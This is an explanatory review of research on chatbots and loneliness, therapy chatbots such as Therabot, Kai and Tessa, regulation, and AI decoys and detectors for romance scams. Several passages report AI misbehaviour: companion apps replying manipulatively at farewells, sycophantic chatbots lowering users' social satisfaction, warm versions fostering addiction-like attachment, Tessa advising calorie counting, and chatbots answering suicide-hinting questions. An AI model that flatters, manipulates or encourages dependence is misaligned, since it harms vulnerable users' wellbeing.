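The result on heavy use attracts more concern. People who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so this result doesn't show that longer use caused the differences. Even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, and the average across all participants was 5.3 minutes.

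### How heavy users can look lonelier when a chatbot changes nothing

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 200 are lonely and score 60 on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, while the other 800 score 40. A chatbot becomes available that has no effect on loneliness. Half of the lonely people become heavy users, compared with a tenth of the others.

The 180 heavy users, 100 of them lonely and 80 not, now have an average loneliness score of 51. The other 820 people average 42. A survey would show heavy users to be about 9 points lonelier, although nobody's score had changed. If researchers had instead chosen 500 of the 1,000 people at random to use the chatbot, each group would have included about 100 lonely people and averaged about 44.

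Measuring loneliness at the start, as Fang and colleagues did, removes this error but leaves a related one. Suppose 100 people all start with a loneliness score of 40, and 20 of them lose a close friend during the study. Those 20 people's scores rise to 50, and they use the chatbot more because they have fewer people to talk to. At the end, the heavy users are 10 points lonelier than people who started with the same score, even though the chatbot did not cause the difference.

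The example doesn't show that heavy use is harmless, since the same survey results could appear if the chatbot had made people lonelier.

### Does a warmer chatbot help more?

People felt more heard by a caring chatbot, so a warmer one might do more good over time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the internal activity of an open-weight model to produce five versions, from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and sought a relationship.

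Warmth made no detectable difference to a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. The estimate was 0.04 standard deviations in favour of the warmer versions (95% confidence interval -0.02 to 0.10). This is more informative than the null result from 183 people because it rules out all but a very small average effect.

Warmth did increase attachment. People who had talked to the warmer versions were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. Yet the warmer versions became less appealing with time. Their lead in engagement over the colder ones fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth.

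Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern also seen in addiction. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person showed this pattern. The finding comes from questionnaire scores over one month, not diagnoses, so 23% is not an estimate of how many participants were addicted.

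Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the warmest put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models and found that models had become warmer each year from 2023 to 2025. The typical 2025 model was still somewhat less warm than the version that produced the most attachment, so further warming could make general assistants harder to give up without reducing loneliness.

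Flattering chatbots may make people less satisfied with their real social lives. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Those who discussed personal matters with a flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who had a neutral one. The flattery group spent no less time with other people. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which may explain their lower satisfaction.

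This effect is also small, about 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers had planned to treat the measure as exploratory. But it suggests a kind of harm that a study of time spent with friends would miss. In a separate experiment, 55% of people given a choice of three chatbot styles preferred to keep talking to the flattering one.

### Telling people to start, and telling people to stop

Two trials published in the second half of 2026 come closer to answering the question most people care about: whether life is lonelier with a chatbot or without one. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, gives the sample as 12,365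 people, by far the largest of the trials.

The people told to chat became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives. They reported more depressive feelings and ate more dinners alone. The dinner count is useful evidence because someone who expects AI to be bad for them might report feeling lonelier, but is less likely to miscount meals.

Neither the paper's abstract nor Osmonbekov gives the size of these effects. In a sample this large, a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations could be statistically significant, so the harm might be real but too small for most people to notice. The control group also had no daily task. Being told to talk or write about your personal life every day might make you dwell on your problems, even without a chatbot. Fréget himself suggested to Osmonbekov that AI conversations may prolong rumination and leave people a little less inclined to go out.

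In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid people to stop using AI assistants. They blocked access for 625 Americans who used ChatGPT every day, for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The 14-day group also saw more people in person, and did not spend significantly more or less time working.

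Hardly any of these people were using ChatGPT as a companion. Most of them (84%) used it most often for productivity, and only 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues think AI may replace the small exchanges people have when they ask each other for help, such as ringing a relative for a recipe. About 8% of those who stopped for two weeks mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. If that explanation is right, even an assistant with no persona could make someone slightly lonelier.

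The result calls for some caution because more people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the 14-day group (14%), although the estimates were similar when the researchers corrected for this. Participants also knew they were giving up AI, so some may have made a special effort to see friends.

Two weeks after the trial, the group that had stopped for longer was still less lonely than the other group, by 0.16 standard deviations, and reported using AI less. But among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, actual use did not differ significantly between the groups. The renewed friendships may have lasted even after people resumed their old AI habits, or people's answers may have reflected what they thought the break should have done for them.

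### Does loneliness lead to use, or use to loneliness?

A month-long trial is short compared with many relationships, but researchers can't easily assign people to a companion chatbot for a year. Folk and Dunn (2026) instead followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* According to Hedrih (2026), lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship, and those who did so tended to become lonelier afterwards.

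This is better evidence for both directions than a single survey, because following people over time shows which change came first. But losing a friend, as in the worked example, would produce the same sequence if it led first to more chatting and then to months of growing isolation.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use the companion app Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots intensively tended to keep doing so, and those who kept it up reported lower wellbeing. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for most of the link between sustained intensive use and lower wellbeing.

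The link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing through reduced in-person contact was very weak. People who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively spent, on average, 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each additional standard deviation of time with others was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a difference in wellbeing of roughly 0.02 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use and time with others in the same follow-up survey, so some users may have lost touch with friends before turning to chatbots.

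A quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using Character.AI. Nearly two thirds of the original users didn't answer it, and they may have been doing much better or much worse than those who did.

### Why the results differ

The table sets out the trials that measured loneliness or something close to it.

| Trial | Length | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | Doing nothing | Down 7 points in 100 with a chatbot, up 5 without |
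| De Freitas and colleagues | 7 days | Answering questions | About 5 points lower in 100 just after chatting |
| Li and colleagues | 14 days | Journal or human partner | Same as journal, worse than human partner |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days | Word games | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 days | Other versions of ChatGPT | Tiny differences between versions |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | A colder chatbot | No detectable difference |
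| Fréget and colleagues | 28 days | Life as usual | Lonelier with a chatbot |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days | One day without AI | 0.10 standard deviations less lonely without AI |

Chatbots look most effective when researchers measure loneliness straight after a chat and compare the result with doing nothing. Sitting alone for 15 minutes made people lonelier, which made the other conditions look better by comparison. The comparison is fair when doing nothing is the realistic alternative, as it may be for someone awake at three in the morning. The trial with human partners is a better guide for someone who would otherwise have phoned a friend.

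Participants' expectations can also affect the results, because people know whether they have been given a chatbot. PsyPost raises this problem about a study by Lu and Guo in which Replika appeared to reduce students' loneliness. Kirk and colleagues largely avoided it by giving everyone a chatbot and varying only its manner, and they found no benefit from a warmer manner.

Most participants had no attachment to the chatbot the researchers gave them. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, 72% had never used a companion app. Someone who has spent two years with a Replika partner might get more comfort from it than a volunteer gets from an assigned chatbot, and might also have more to lose. Researchers could pay such people to take a break, as Zhao and colleagues did with ChatGPT users, but this could be cruel. After the companion app Soulmate closed, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble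 sleeping, according to research cited by Nguyen and colleagues. A gradual reduction in use, with support and the right to stop at any time, would be easier to defend.

The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, concluded that the evidence on companion apps was mixed. Some studies find benefits or no measurable effect, while others link heavy use to loneliness, dependence and less contact with other people, a pattern the report attributed to a small share of users. Two later trials, the French one and the one by Zhao and colleagues, point towards slightly more loneliness with AI than without it. They make a lasting benefit for the average adult look less likely, but they are only two trials, and only the French one tested personal conversations.

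### The people the trials leave out

An average can hide serious harm to a few people. If a chatbot made 5% of users lonelier by a full standard deviation and everyone else less lonely by 0.05 standard deviations, the average would barely move and a trial would report no effect.

The people most likely to be in that 5% are largely missing from these studies. The trials recruited university students and adults, mostly through online panels. None set out to study school-age teenagers, who are among the keenest users of companion apps, and none specifically recruited people who had dementia, had recently been bereaved or were in a suicidal crisis. Someone too unwell to complete a daily questionnaire for four weeks would probably drop out or never sign up.

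Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. She mentions no comparison group, and people who join a programme when they feel especially lonely often feel better later without any help. The same problem affects an encouraging result in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Sasin's summary of work by De Freitas and colleagues, which is that companions help lonelier people more. People with the highest loneliness scores have the most room to improve, and some of them will have been measured on an unusually bad day.

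The best-known evidence about people at risk of suicide is a survey, not a trial. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples and colleagues surveyed students who used Replika when it ran on a much older language model. The students were lonelier than average, and 3% said Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. De Freitas's review describes this as helping to prevent suicide, which is a stronger claim because most people who have suicidal thoughts don't attempt suicide.

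The survey can't show whether Replika prevented more harm than it caused. Suicidal thoughts often pass, and nobody can know what would have happened to these students without Replika. The survey also could not include anyone who had died, and it was less likely to reach people who had deleted the app because it made them feel worse. Still, there is no reason to doubt that the students were sincere, and a chatbot that answers at once could well help someone through a bad night.

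A trial could compare such people fairly only if it had a crisis protocol and staff who could step in. Researchers who test chatbots as treatment are better placed to provide both.

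## Chatbots built and tested as treatment

Some researchers have built chatbots to treat mental illness and tested them on people with clinical symptoms. The best-known is Therabot, which a laboratory at Dartmouth College has been developing since 2019. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues published its first trial in the journal *NEJM AI* in March 2025. The trial is probably the strongest evidence that a chatbot running on a language model can help people who are unwell.

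### The Therabot trial

The trial enrolled 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these. The researchers randomly gave 106 the app and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted people to chat every day for four weeks, then left them free to use it for another four. Participants typed whatever they liked, and a model trained on expert-written therapy dialogues replied. Its replies drew mainly on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

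National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that the Therabot group's average score on a depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 27, fell by 6.1 points after four weeks and 7.9 after eight. The waiting group's average fell by 2.6 and 4.2. Therabot's users also improved more on anxiety, by about 0.8 standard deviations at both points, and on concerns about weight, by 0.8 at four weeks and 0.6 at eight.

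Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) cites a 51% reduction in depressive symptoms among Therabot's users. That figure compares users' scores with their own earlier scores, and by eight weeks the waitlist group had improved about half as much without the app. The gap between the groups, 3.5 to 3.7 points, is a better estimate of what Therabot added, and is still a worthwhile benefit for four weeks with an app.

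On average, people used Therabot for more than six hours and sent it 260 messages, though individual totals ranged from one message to 1,557. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that they felt they could trust it about as much as a mental health professional. But nobody saw a human therapist as part of the trial, so the comparison is with ratings from patients in other studies. A strong bond also doesn't prove that treatment is good, since people trusted the chatbot in the scam experiment too.

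Staff read all of Therabot's messages after it sent them. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Participants sent roughly 27,600 messages, so staff made only about one correction for every 2,100. But at the same rate of safety contacts per user, a service with a million users would have to make about 140,000. The trial tested Therabot with staff monitoring it, so it can't show how safe the chatbot would be without them.

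### What a waiting-list comparison cannot show

A waiting list accounts for people who would have recovered anyway, because both groups have the same time to recover, but it can't show that the chatbot's therapy caused the difference between them. Therabot's users knew they had received something new, got daily prompts and had a reason to feel hopeful. People on the waiting list may have been disappointed, or put off looking for other help. Therabot's advantage might have been much smaller if the comparison group had used an ordinary chatbot or a good self-help book.

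Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, tested this more directly. They assigned 147 adults to a purpose-built therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT (GPT-4o), or neither. After three weeks, depression scores had fallen 2.7 points more in the therapy chatbot group, and 2.5 points more in the ChatGPT group, than in the group given neither.

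This doesn't prove that they work equally well. The trial was small and many people dropped out, so the true difference could be more than 2 points in either direction. The participants also weren't in psychiatric treatment, and many may have had little need for it. But the result makes it harder to credit a chatbot's clinical design when its users improve more than people on a waiting list.

Reviews of other trials had broadly similar results. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials with university students, found that chatbots reduced depression and anxiety by about 0.4 standard deviations compared with little or no treatment. It found no reliable extra benefit in the two comparisons with another conversational program. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and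 depression* found a similar effect on depression across ten studies but almost none on anxiety across eight.

Results have been less encouraging when researchers offered chatbots to patients in ordinary care. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial of the chatbot Wysa among people waiting for therapy from Britain's National Health Service. Only 99 of the 625 patients invited agreed to take part, and 76 entered the trial. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.6 points both with Wysa and without it, but so many people dropped out that the trial could have missed a real benefit. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes another study, in which access to a generative AI chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression among new and expectant mothers over a year.

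Studies with no comparison group are much harder to interpret. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 adults who used a model trained for mental health. Average depression scores fell by 0.93 standard deviations in ten weeks. That looks larger than the effect of most therapies, but some of the improvement may have happened without the chatbot, as it did in Therabot's waiting group. The researchers also classed 57% of participants as not responding.

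### Two trials with students

The wellbeing app Flourish is built around a chatbot called Sunnie, which suggests activities such as breathing exercises or paying someone a compliment. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* reports a six-week trial of the app with 486 students at three American institutions, again with a waiting-list control group. Students with the app reported more positive feelings, greater resilience and a stronger sense of belonging. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. Most of the students weren't ill, so there was less room for these to improve.

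The benefits were small, and the evidence for each was fairly weak. Six of the eight main wellbeing measures improved, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, but none of these results would pass a strict correction for eight tests. It is somewhat reassuring that most of the measures improved, although people who feel better in one way tend to report feeling better in others.

Two of the researchers work for Flourish's maker and sit on its board. A third, Julian De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it. He also led the farewell study in which Flourish was the only app that never replied manipulatively. The researchers who recruited the students and collected the data had no such ties, and the team published its data and code.

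The largest trial to compare a chatbot with another treatment tested Kai, a commercial chatbot used through WhatsApp or iMessage. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, also by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, seems to report the same trial with 995 students. The table gives average scores from the first paper, where lower is better.

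| Group | Anxiety before (0–21) | Anxiety after | Depression before (0–27) | Depression after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.2 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Group therapy | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Waiting list | 7.5 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 8.9 |

Kai's users improved by less than a point on anxiety, and more than half of their 2-point advantage arose because the other students got worse. On anxiety, group therapy did no better than waiting, so Kai didn't beat a human-led treatment that was working. The therapy groups had about 20 members each, which left little time for anyone's particular worries. Group therapy did help with depression, but Kai's advantage over it there was not significant by the researchers' own threshold.

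The trial ran from April to October 2025, which included Israel's war with Iran in June. The war may be why the other students became more anxious, and a chatbot that answers at any hour could be especially useful at such a time. If so, the result would be a poor guide to the chatbot's effect in calmer places.

The researchers ran the study in collaboration with Kai's maker, according to The Jerusalem Post. They call it pre-registered, meaning they filed their plans in advance, but the registration is dated a month after data collection began.

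The loneliest students spent 124 minutes a week with Kai, compared with 61 for the least lonely, and their anxiety improved more. In OpenAI and MIT's ChatGPT trial, heavier users ended up lonelier. People in both trials chose how long to chat, so these results don't show whether longer use caused either change. Time spent on coping exercises may still do more good than the same time spent on small talk.

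### Tessa, a tested chatbot that changed

Tessa is an example of a chatbot that passed a trial and later caused harm. It was a programme to prevent eating disorders, with replies that researchers had written in advance. In a trial with about 700 women at risk, it reduced concerns about weight and shape compared with a waiting list. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, was offering Tessa to the public in 2023 as the charity closed its telephone helpline.

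That May, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had advised her to count calories and weigh herself regularly. This is ordinary diet advice, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The charity withdrew the chatbot within days. NPR reported that the company hosting Tessa had added a generative AI feature, which could write replies the researchers had never approved. The charity said it hadn't known about the change.

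The trial had tested a different product under the same name. This can happen with any chatbot that runs on a language model, because a company can replace the model overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A drug company can't change a pill's ingredients and keep relying on the old trial. A sensible rule would be to repeat at least the safety tests whenever the model changes, and to tell the clinics and charities that recommend the chatbot about the change.

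### How general chatbots answer people in crisis

Many people who want therapy from a chatbot will use a general one. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested how chatbots respond to symptoms of serious mental illness. They tested GPT-4o, several of Meta's Llama models, and chatbots that people could use for therapy, including a "therapist" character on Character.AI.

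One test message came from a person convinced they were already dead, and the models often failed to question the belief. In another, the user mentioned a personal setback and then asked a factual question that hinted at suicide. Some chatbots simply answered it, which could have helped the person carry out a plan. Larger and newer models were not reliably better. Human therapists who saw the same messages did much better than the chatbots.

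These were 2024 models, and OpenAI's own tests suggest that its later ones handle such conversations far better. But *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a review from July 2026, reports that tests of leading models still found substantial gaps in safety and consistency, particularly over several turns of conversation. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, also describes research that scored a chatbot's psychotherapy on a scale meant for human therapists. The chatbot did well on empathy but didn't consistently adapt CBT techniques to the person. Users notice warmth most easily, so they may overrate the treatment they're getting.

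None of this contradicts the Therabot trial, because Therabot had special training and staff who read its messages. For the same reason, the trial's results shouldn't reassure anyone about other chatbots.

### Which design features matter

Clinical chatbots differ from companion apps in several ways, but researchers have tested hardly any of the differences separately.

The most direct tests of chatbots designed for therapy compare them with general-purpose ones. Kuta and colleagues found no clear advantage for a therapy chatbot over ChatGPT. *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a pilot with 45 students, found that the wording of students' messages became more positive with a therapy-based chatbot than with a general one. Students also kept to the programme better with the therapy-based chatbot, whereas Kuta and colleagues' participants completed more sessions with ChatGPT. Neither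 study was large enough to be conclusive.

No trial described here compared the same chatbot with and without human supervision. Staff did find mistakes in Therabot's replies and made 13 corrections, but only after the participant had read the message, which may be too late in a crisis. Kai and Flourish rely on software to flag worrying conversations for people to review, which is cheaper but works only if the software detects them.

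That software is also the first step in their crisis protocols. Hull and colleagues report that clinicians who checked their system's safeguards found that it had escalated cases appropriately. Nobody has shown that such a protocol prevents suicides, which are too rare for trials of this size to measure. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports no serious adverse events among Kai's 336 users. With that many people, the true rate could still be almost 1%, and the trial had excluded anyone who was acutely suicidal. Requiring a crisis protocol is still reasonable, since the alternative is to do nothing when someone asks for help.

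The limits on how long people use these chatbots come mostly from the trials, not the products. Therabot's users could keep chatting after the first four weeks, and three quarters of Kai's users wanted to continue after the study. Flourish rewards people with badges and a streak counter, much as companion apps do. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* describes a trial that did restrict a chatbot to scheduled sessions, but everyone in the AI group had the same restriction, so the trial can't show whether the limit helped.

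The most interesting untested feature is encouragement to see other people. Flourish's researchers suspect it explains why students felt they belonged more, and a companion that asks why the user is with someone else does the opposite. A trial could test this cheaply by giving everyone the same chatbot and turning off the encouragement for half of them.

### Woebot's closure and the regulators

Woebot was one of the first therapy chatbots to have a randomised trial. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, found in a two-week trial of 70 people that it reduced depression more than an information book did. Woebot mainly used replies that people had written in advance, which made it less fluent than ChatGPT but much more predictable. About 1.5 million people had used it by the time its maker closed the app on 30 June 2025.

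Alison Darcy, Woebot's founder, told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the requirements of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. She also said that AI was moving faster than the FDA, which had no clear route for products using language models.

In the United States, whether a chatbot counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker claims it does. A company that claims its product treats depression generally needs the FDA's permission to sell it, while one that claims only to support general wellbeing usually doesn't. Flourish's makers describe it as a wellbeing resource that gives no diagnosis or medical advice. A general assistant can also discuss a user's depression for hours, even if its maker doesn't claim that it treats depression.

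An FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025, when the agency had not yet authorised any such product. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot project, testified. By July 2026 he and Heinz had founded a company to bring Therabot to patients, but the chatbot was still in beta testing, and further trials were finishing or about to start. The current rules can therefore keep a carefully tested chatbot off the market while people use untested ones for the same purpose. It would make more sense to judge general chatbots partly by how people use them, and to require basic crisis safeguards from all of them, than to approve treatments with less evidence.

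## Chatbots used against scammers and to warn their targets

Complete transcripts of long scams are rare because few researchers have time to keep hundreds of scammers talking for weeks. Researchers at the University of California San Diego built CHATTERBOX, a system in which a language model poses as a potential victim. Others are building tools that read suspicious conversations and warn the real target, who may not want to be warned.

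### How CHATTERBOX plays the victim

*Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes 37 invented personas with jobs, families, hobbies and computer-generated selfies. The personas had accounts on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky, where software liked and reposted popular content so that scammers would notice the accounts. The software never wrote to anyone first.

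For each reply, the model received the persona's details and the time-stamped conversation, so it could say good morning at the right hour and apologise after a long gap. Other models turned scammers' photos and voice notes into text. A person decided whether to answer each new contact, approved the first ten exchanges and checked again after every ten further messages from the scammer. Staff also had to approve any selfie and any move to another app, and they ended conversations that didn't look like scams.

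In seven weeks from July 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts contacted the personas, and the system talked to 568 of them. Conversations with at least ten turns averaged 44 messages over nearly eight days. The longest had 487 messages and lasted 46 days. The language model cost just over $2 a day, not counting phones or staff. This suggests that scammers could also automate long conversations with real people very cheaply.

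### What the scammers revealed

Scammers asked to move to another app in 63% of conversations, usually within about the first 25 messages. WhatsApp accounted for 54% of these requests and Telegram for 19%. About a third of conversations did move, and these had medians of 55 to 73 messages, compared with about 20 for the rest. The move may not have caused the difference in length, because scammers who were already keen were probably more likely to ask.

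The payment channels included cryptocurrency wallets, Cash App, Zelle and PayPal. But wallet addresses appeared in only 2.9% of conversations, typically after more than 70 messages. The researchers had told the model to refuse gift cards and to invent problems with other methods so that scammers would offer more. The results can help banks find accounts to investigate, but they don't show which methods scammers prefer.

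An automated classifier found flattery, shared interests or other rapport-building in 96% of conversations, and urgency or scarcity in only 7%. Some scammers brought up fraud themselves. One wrote, "There are many scammers hiding under the guise of cryptocurrencies". A new friend who warns you about scams may be trying to make a later request seem less suspicious.

### Other decoys, and the publicity around them

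In August 2026 Ariana Mirian presented similar research at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference. SC Media filed its report, *Talk to the LLM*, under Black Hat, a larger conference in the city that week. Mirian had tracked more than 1,000 conversations. Scammers asked to switch apps after about 25 exchanges in roughly two thirds of cases, and asked for money after about 60. She has a commercial interest in these results, because she founded BeeSafe AI with Spokoyny and Vogler to sell this approach to banks, phone companies and governments.

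Mirian said scammers were not yet using much AI. But Witts (2026), in *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams*, reports that Eric Huber of TD Bank demonstrated translation software and reply generators used by scam gangs at Black Hat. Both accounts could be accurate, because a decoy sees only the message that arrives and usually can't tell whether a worker typed it or pasted it from ChatGPT, though one of CHATTERBOX's scammers sent what looked like an instruction to a language model to improve a sentence.

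Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, evaluated an email decoy system. Unlike CHATTERBOX, it wrote first, to 2,638 addresses that scammers had used. Over five months, 48.7% replied. The disclosure rate, a measure of how often scammers revealed details such as a bank account, was about 32%. The operators passed this information to financial institutions. Banks can act on an account number, so disclosure is a better measure of success than conversation length, but it doesn't show how many accounts the banks closed or how much money they saved.

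The best-known decoy is Daisy, an AI "granny" that the British phone company O2 launched in November 2024 as part of an awareness campaign. Daisy turns a caller's speech into text, generates a rambling answer and reads it aloud. Virgin Media O2 reports that Daisy has answered more than 1,000 scam calls, spent hundreds of hours on the phone and kept some callers talking for 40 minutes. The company also said in its launch announcement that Daisy was keeping fraudsters away from real victims, but did not estimate how many.

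Even 500 hours would be only about a week's work for a dozen callers. O2's ordinary defences work on a much larger scale and blocked 89 million texts in 2023. The software developer Willison (2025), in *O2 unveils Daisy, the AI granny wasting scammers' time*, found it hard to tell whether Daisy was a sincere project or a marketing gimmick. Daisy may have done more good by getting people to talk about scams than by occupying scammers.

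### When the scammer is a captive

The person chatting with a decoy may be a trafficked worker whose managers punish missed quotas. A decoy that takes up weeks of that worker's time and never pays could get them beaten.

Spokoyny and colleagues acknowledge that many of these scammers are victims of forced labour. But in discussing ethics, they focus on people the system might mistake for scammers, describe real scammers' motives as antisocial, and don't consider how a failed scam might harm a captive. The university's ethics board approved the deception and judged the risk minimal. The researchers removed contact details from their transcripts and did not try to identify anyone.

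There is still a good case for decoys because they take up time that scammers could otherwise spend on real victims, who could lose their savings. The case is strongest when the evidence helps banks and police act against the people who control the money, and weakest when the aim is to waste a worker's time or make them look foolish. Researchers could reduce the risk by stopping once they have the payment details. In one pilot conversation, the system continued for more than two weeks after the scammer had pushed a fake trading app. Offering the worker help in the chat could be dangerous if a supervisor is reading, even though it might seem kinder.

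### Judging a whole conversation

Filters that check single messages failed to detect romance-baiting in the tests by Gressel and colleagues. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) presents a detector that keeps a running summary of the conversation instead. It checks for signs such as an inconsistent identity, requests for secrecy, a move to another app and talk of money. It updates its risk assessment every few messages, and more often once the conversation looks suspicious.

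Adnan and colleagues tested it on 83 real romance scams and on a mixed set of 128 scams and 150 innocent conversations. The table compares it with simpler methods.

| What the detector could use | Romance scams caught | Mixed scams caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 7.1% | 25.0% | 0.7% |
| Last six messages | 48.2% | 60.9% | 0.0% |
| Whole transcript at once | 97.6% | 96.9% | 1.3% |
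| Running summary (full system) | 100% | 98.4% | 2.7% |

Most of the improvement came from considering the whole conversation. Using the summary was no more accurate overall on the mixed set than reading the full transcript, but on long chats it required only about 1/23 as much text. In half of the romance scams, the detector raised its first alarm by the sixth message, whereas the median conversation had 469 messages.

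That speed is impressive but a little worrying, because little has usually happened by the sixth message. The romance set contained only scams, so a detector that flagged every conversation would also have scored 100%. The innocent conversations came mostly from standard collections of everyday dialogue. When Adnan and colleagues wrote 76 innocent conversations that began like scams, the false alarm rate rose to 6.6%, and the detector flagged two of the ten wrong-number chats. They call 6.6% a realistic upper bound, but their confidence interval extends to 14.5%.

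None of the eight types of conversation in that harder test was a genuine new romance, in which people also exchange compliments, find things in common and move to WhatsApp. If one new online romance in 100 were a scam and the false alarm rate were 6.6%, only about 13% of the warnings would be correct. That would be accurate enough to justify a gentle suggestion to be careful with money, but not to justify blocking the conversation.

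*PreScam* (2026) used 11,573 reported scam conversations to test whether models could predict the scammer's next move and tell whether the scam was nearing its end. The models picked up some cues but struggled to follow how the risk grew. Recognising a scam may be easier than knowing when a warning is most urgent.

### How people respond to warnings

People need some help telling scams from innocent conversations. Adnan and colleagues showed 12 conversations to 100 people, who correctly identified scams 73.5% of the time but innocent conversations only 49.5% of the time. They answered "not sure" in about a fifth of cases. A warning tool could therefore be useful for reassuring people when a conversation is innocent, as well as for alerting them to scams.

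Another 45 people used the detector. After a scam warning, they chose a safe action 87% of the time. In the 33 cases where someone rejected the warning, they chose a safe action 67% of the time, and in 21% they continued the conversation until the warnings became more obvious. The study had no comparison group, and none of the participants were in love with the person in the transcript. Everyone's trust in AI advice stayed the same or rose after the session, a result the researchers found suspiciously uniform.

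*SCRIPTMIND* (2026) ran a fairer trial by randomly assigning warnings to 98 adults aged 20 to 59 during a simulated scam call. One group saw an alert when the caller asked for financial information. Another saw a prediction of the caller's next sentence, along with a warning and a police logo. People can check a prediction against what the caller says next, so a correct one might persuade someone who would dismiss a general warning. But a single call with a stranger can't test whether this would work after months of affection.

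### Asking an assistant about a new partner

People can also show a chatbot their messages and ask whether a new partner is genuine. In *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to build such a chatbot for the messaging app LINE. It tells users which of seven stages a romance scam has reached, explains why and suggests what to do.

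The researchers tested it on 152 extracts from Reddit posts about romance scams, without the surrounding context. It identified the right stage in 100 of them, or 66%. It recognised the first request for money in only 28.6% of cases. In all 20 errors, it chose the next stage, when the scammer keeps asking for more, so the user would still have received a warning about fraud.

The lack of innocent examples is a bigger problem. One extract read, "My grandmother met a man on Facebook Dating", and the correct answer was the first stage of a scam, though many happy couples also meet this way. Liu and colleagues didn't measure false alarms or test the chatbot with users.

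Someone attached to an online partner may also ask about them in a way that invites reassurance. General assistants tend to favour the view a user already holds, so "He's just shy about video calls, isn't he?" could get a worse answer than a neutral question. It would help to paste in the whole conversation and ask what evidence would show that the partner is lying.

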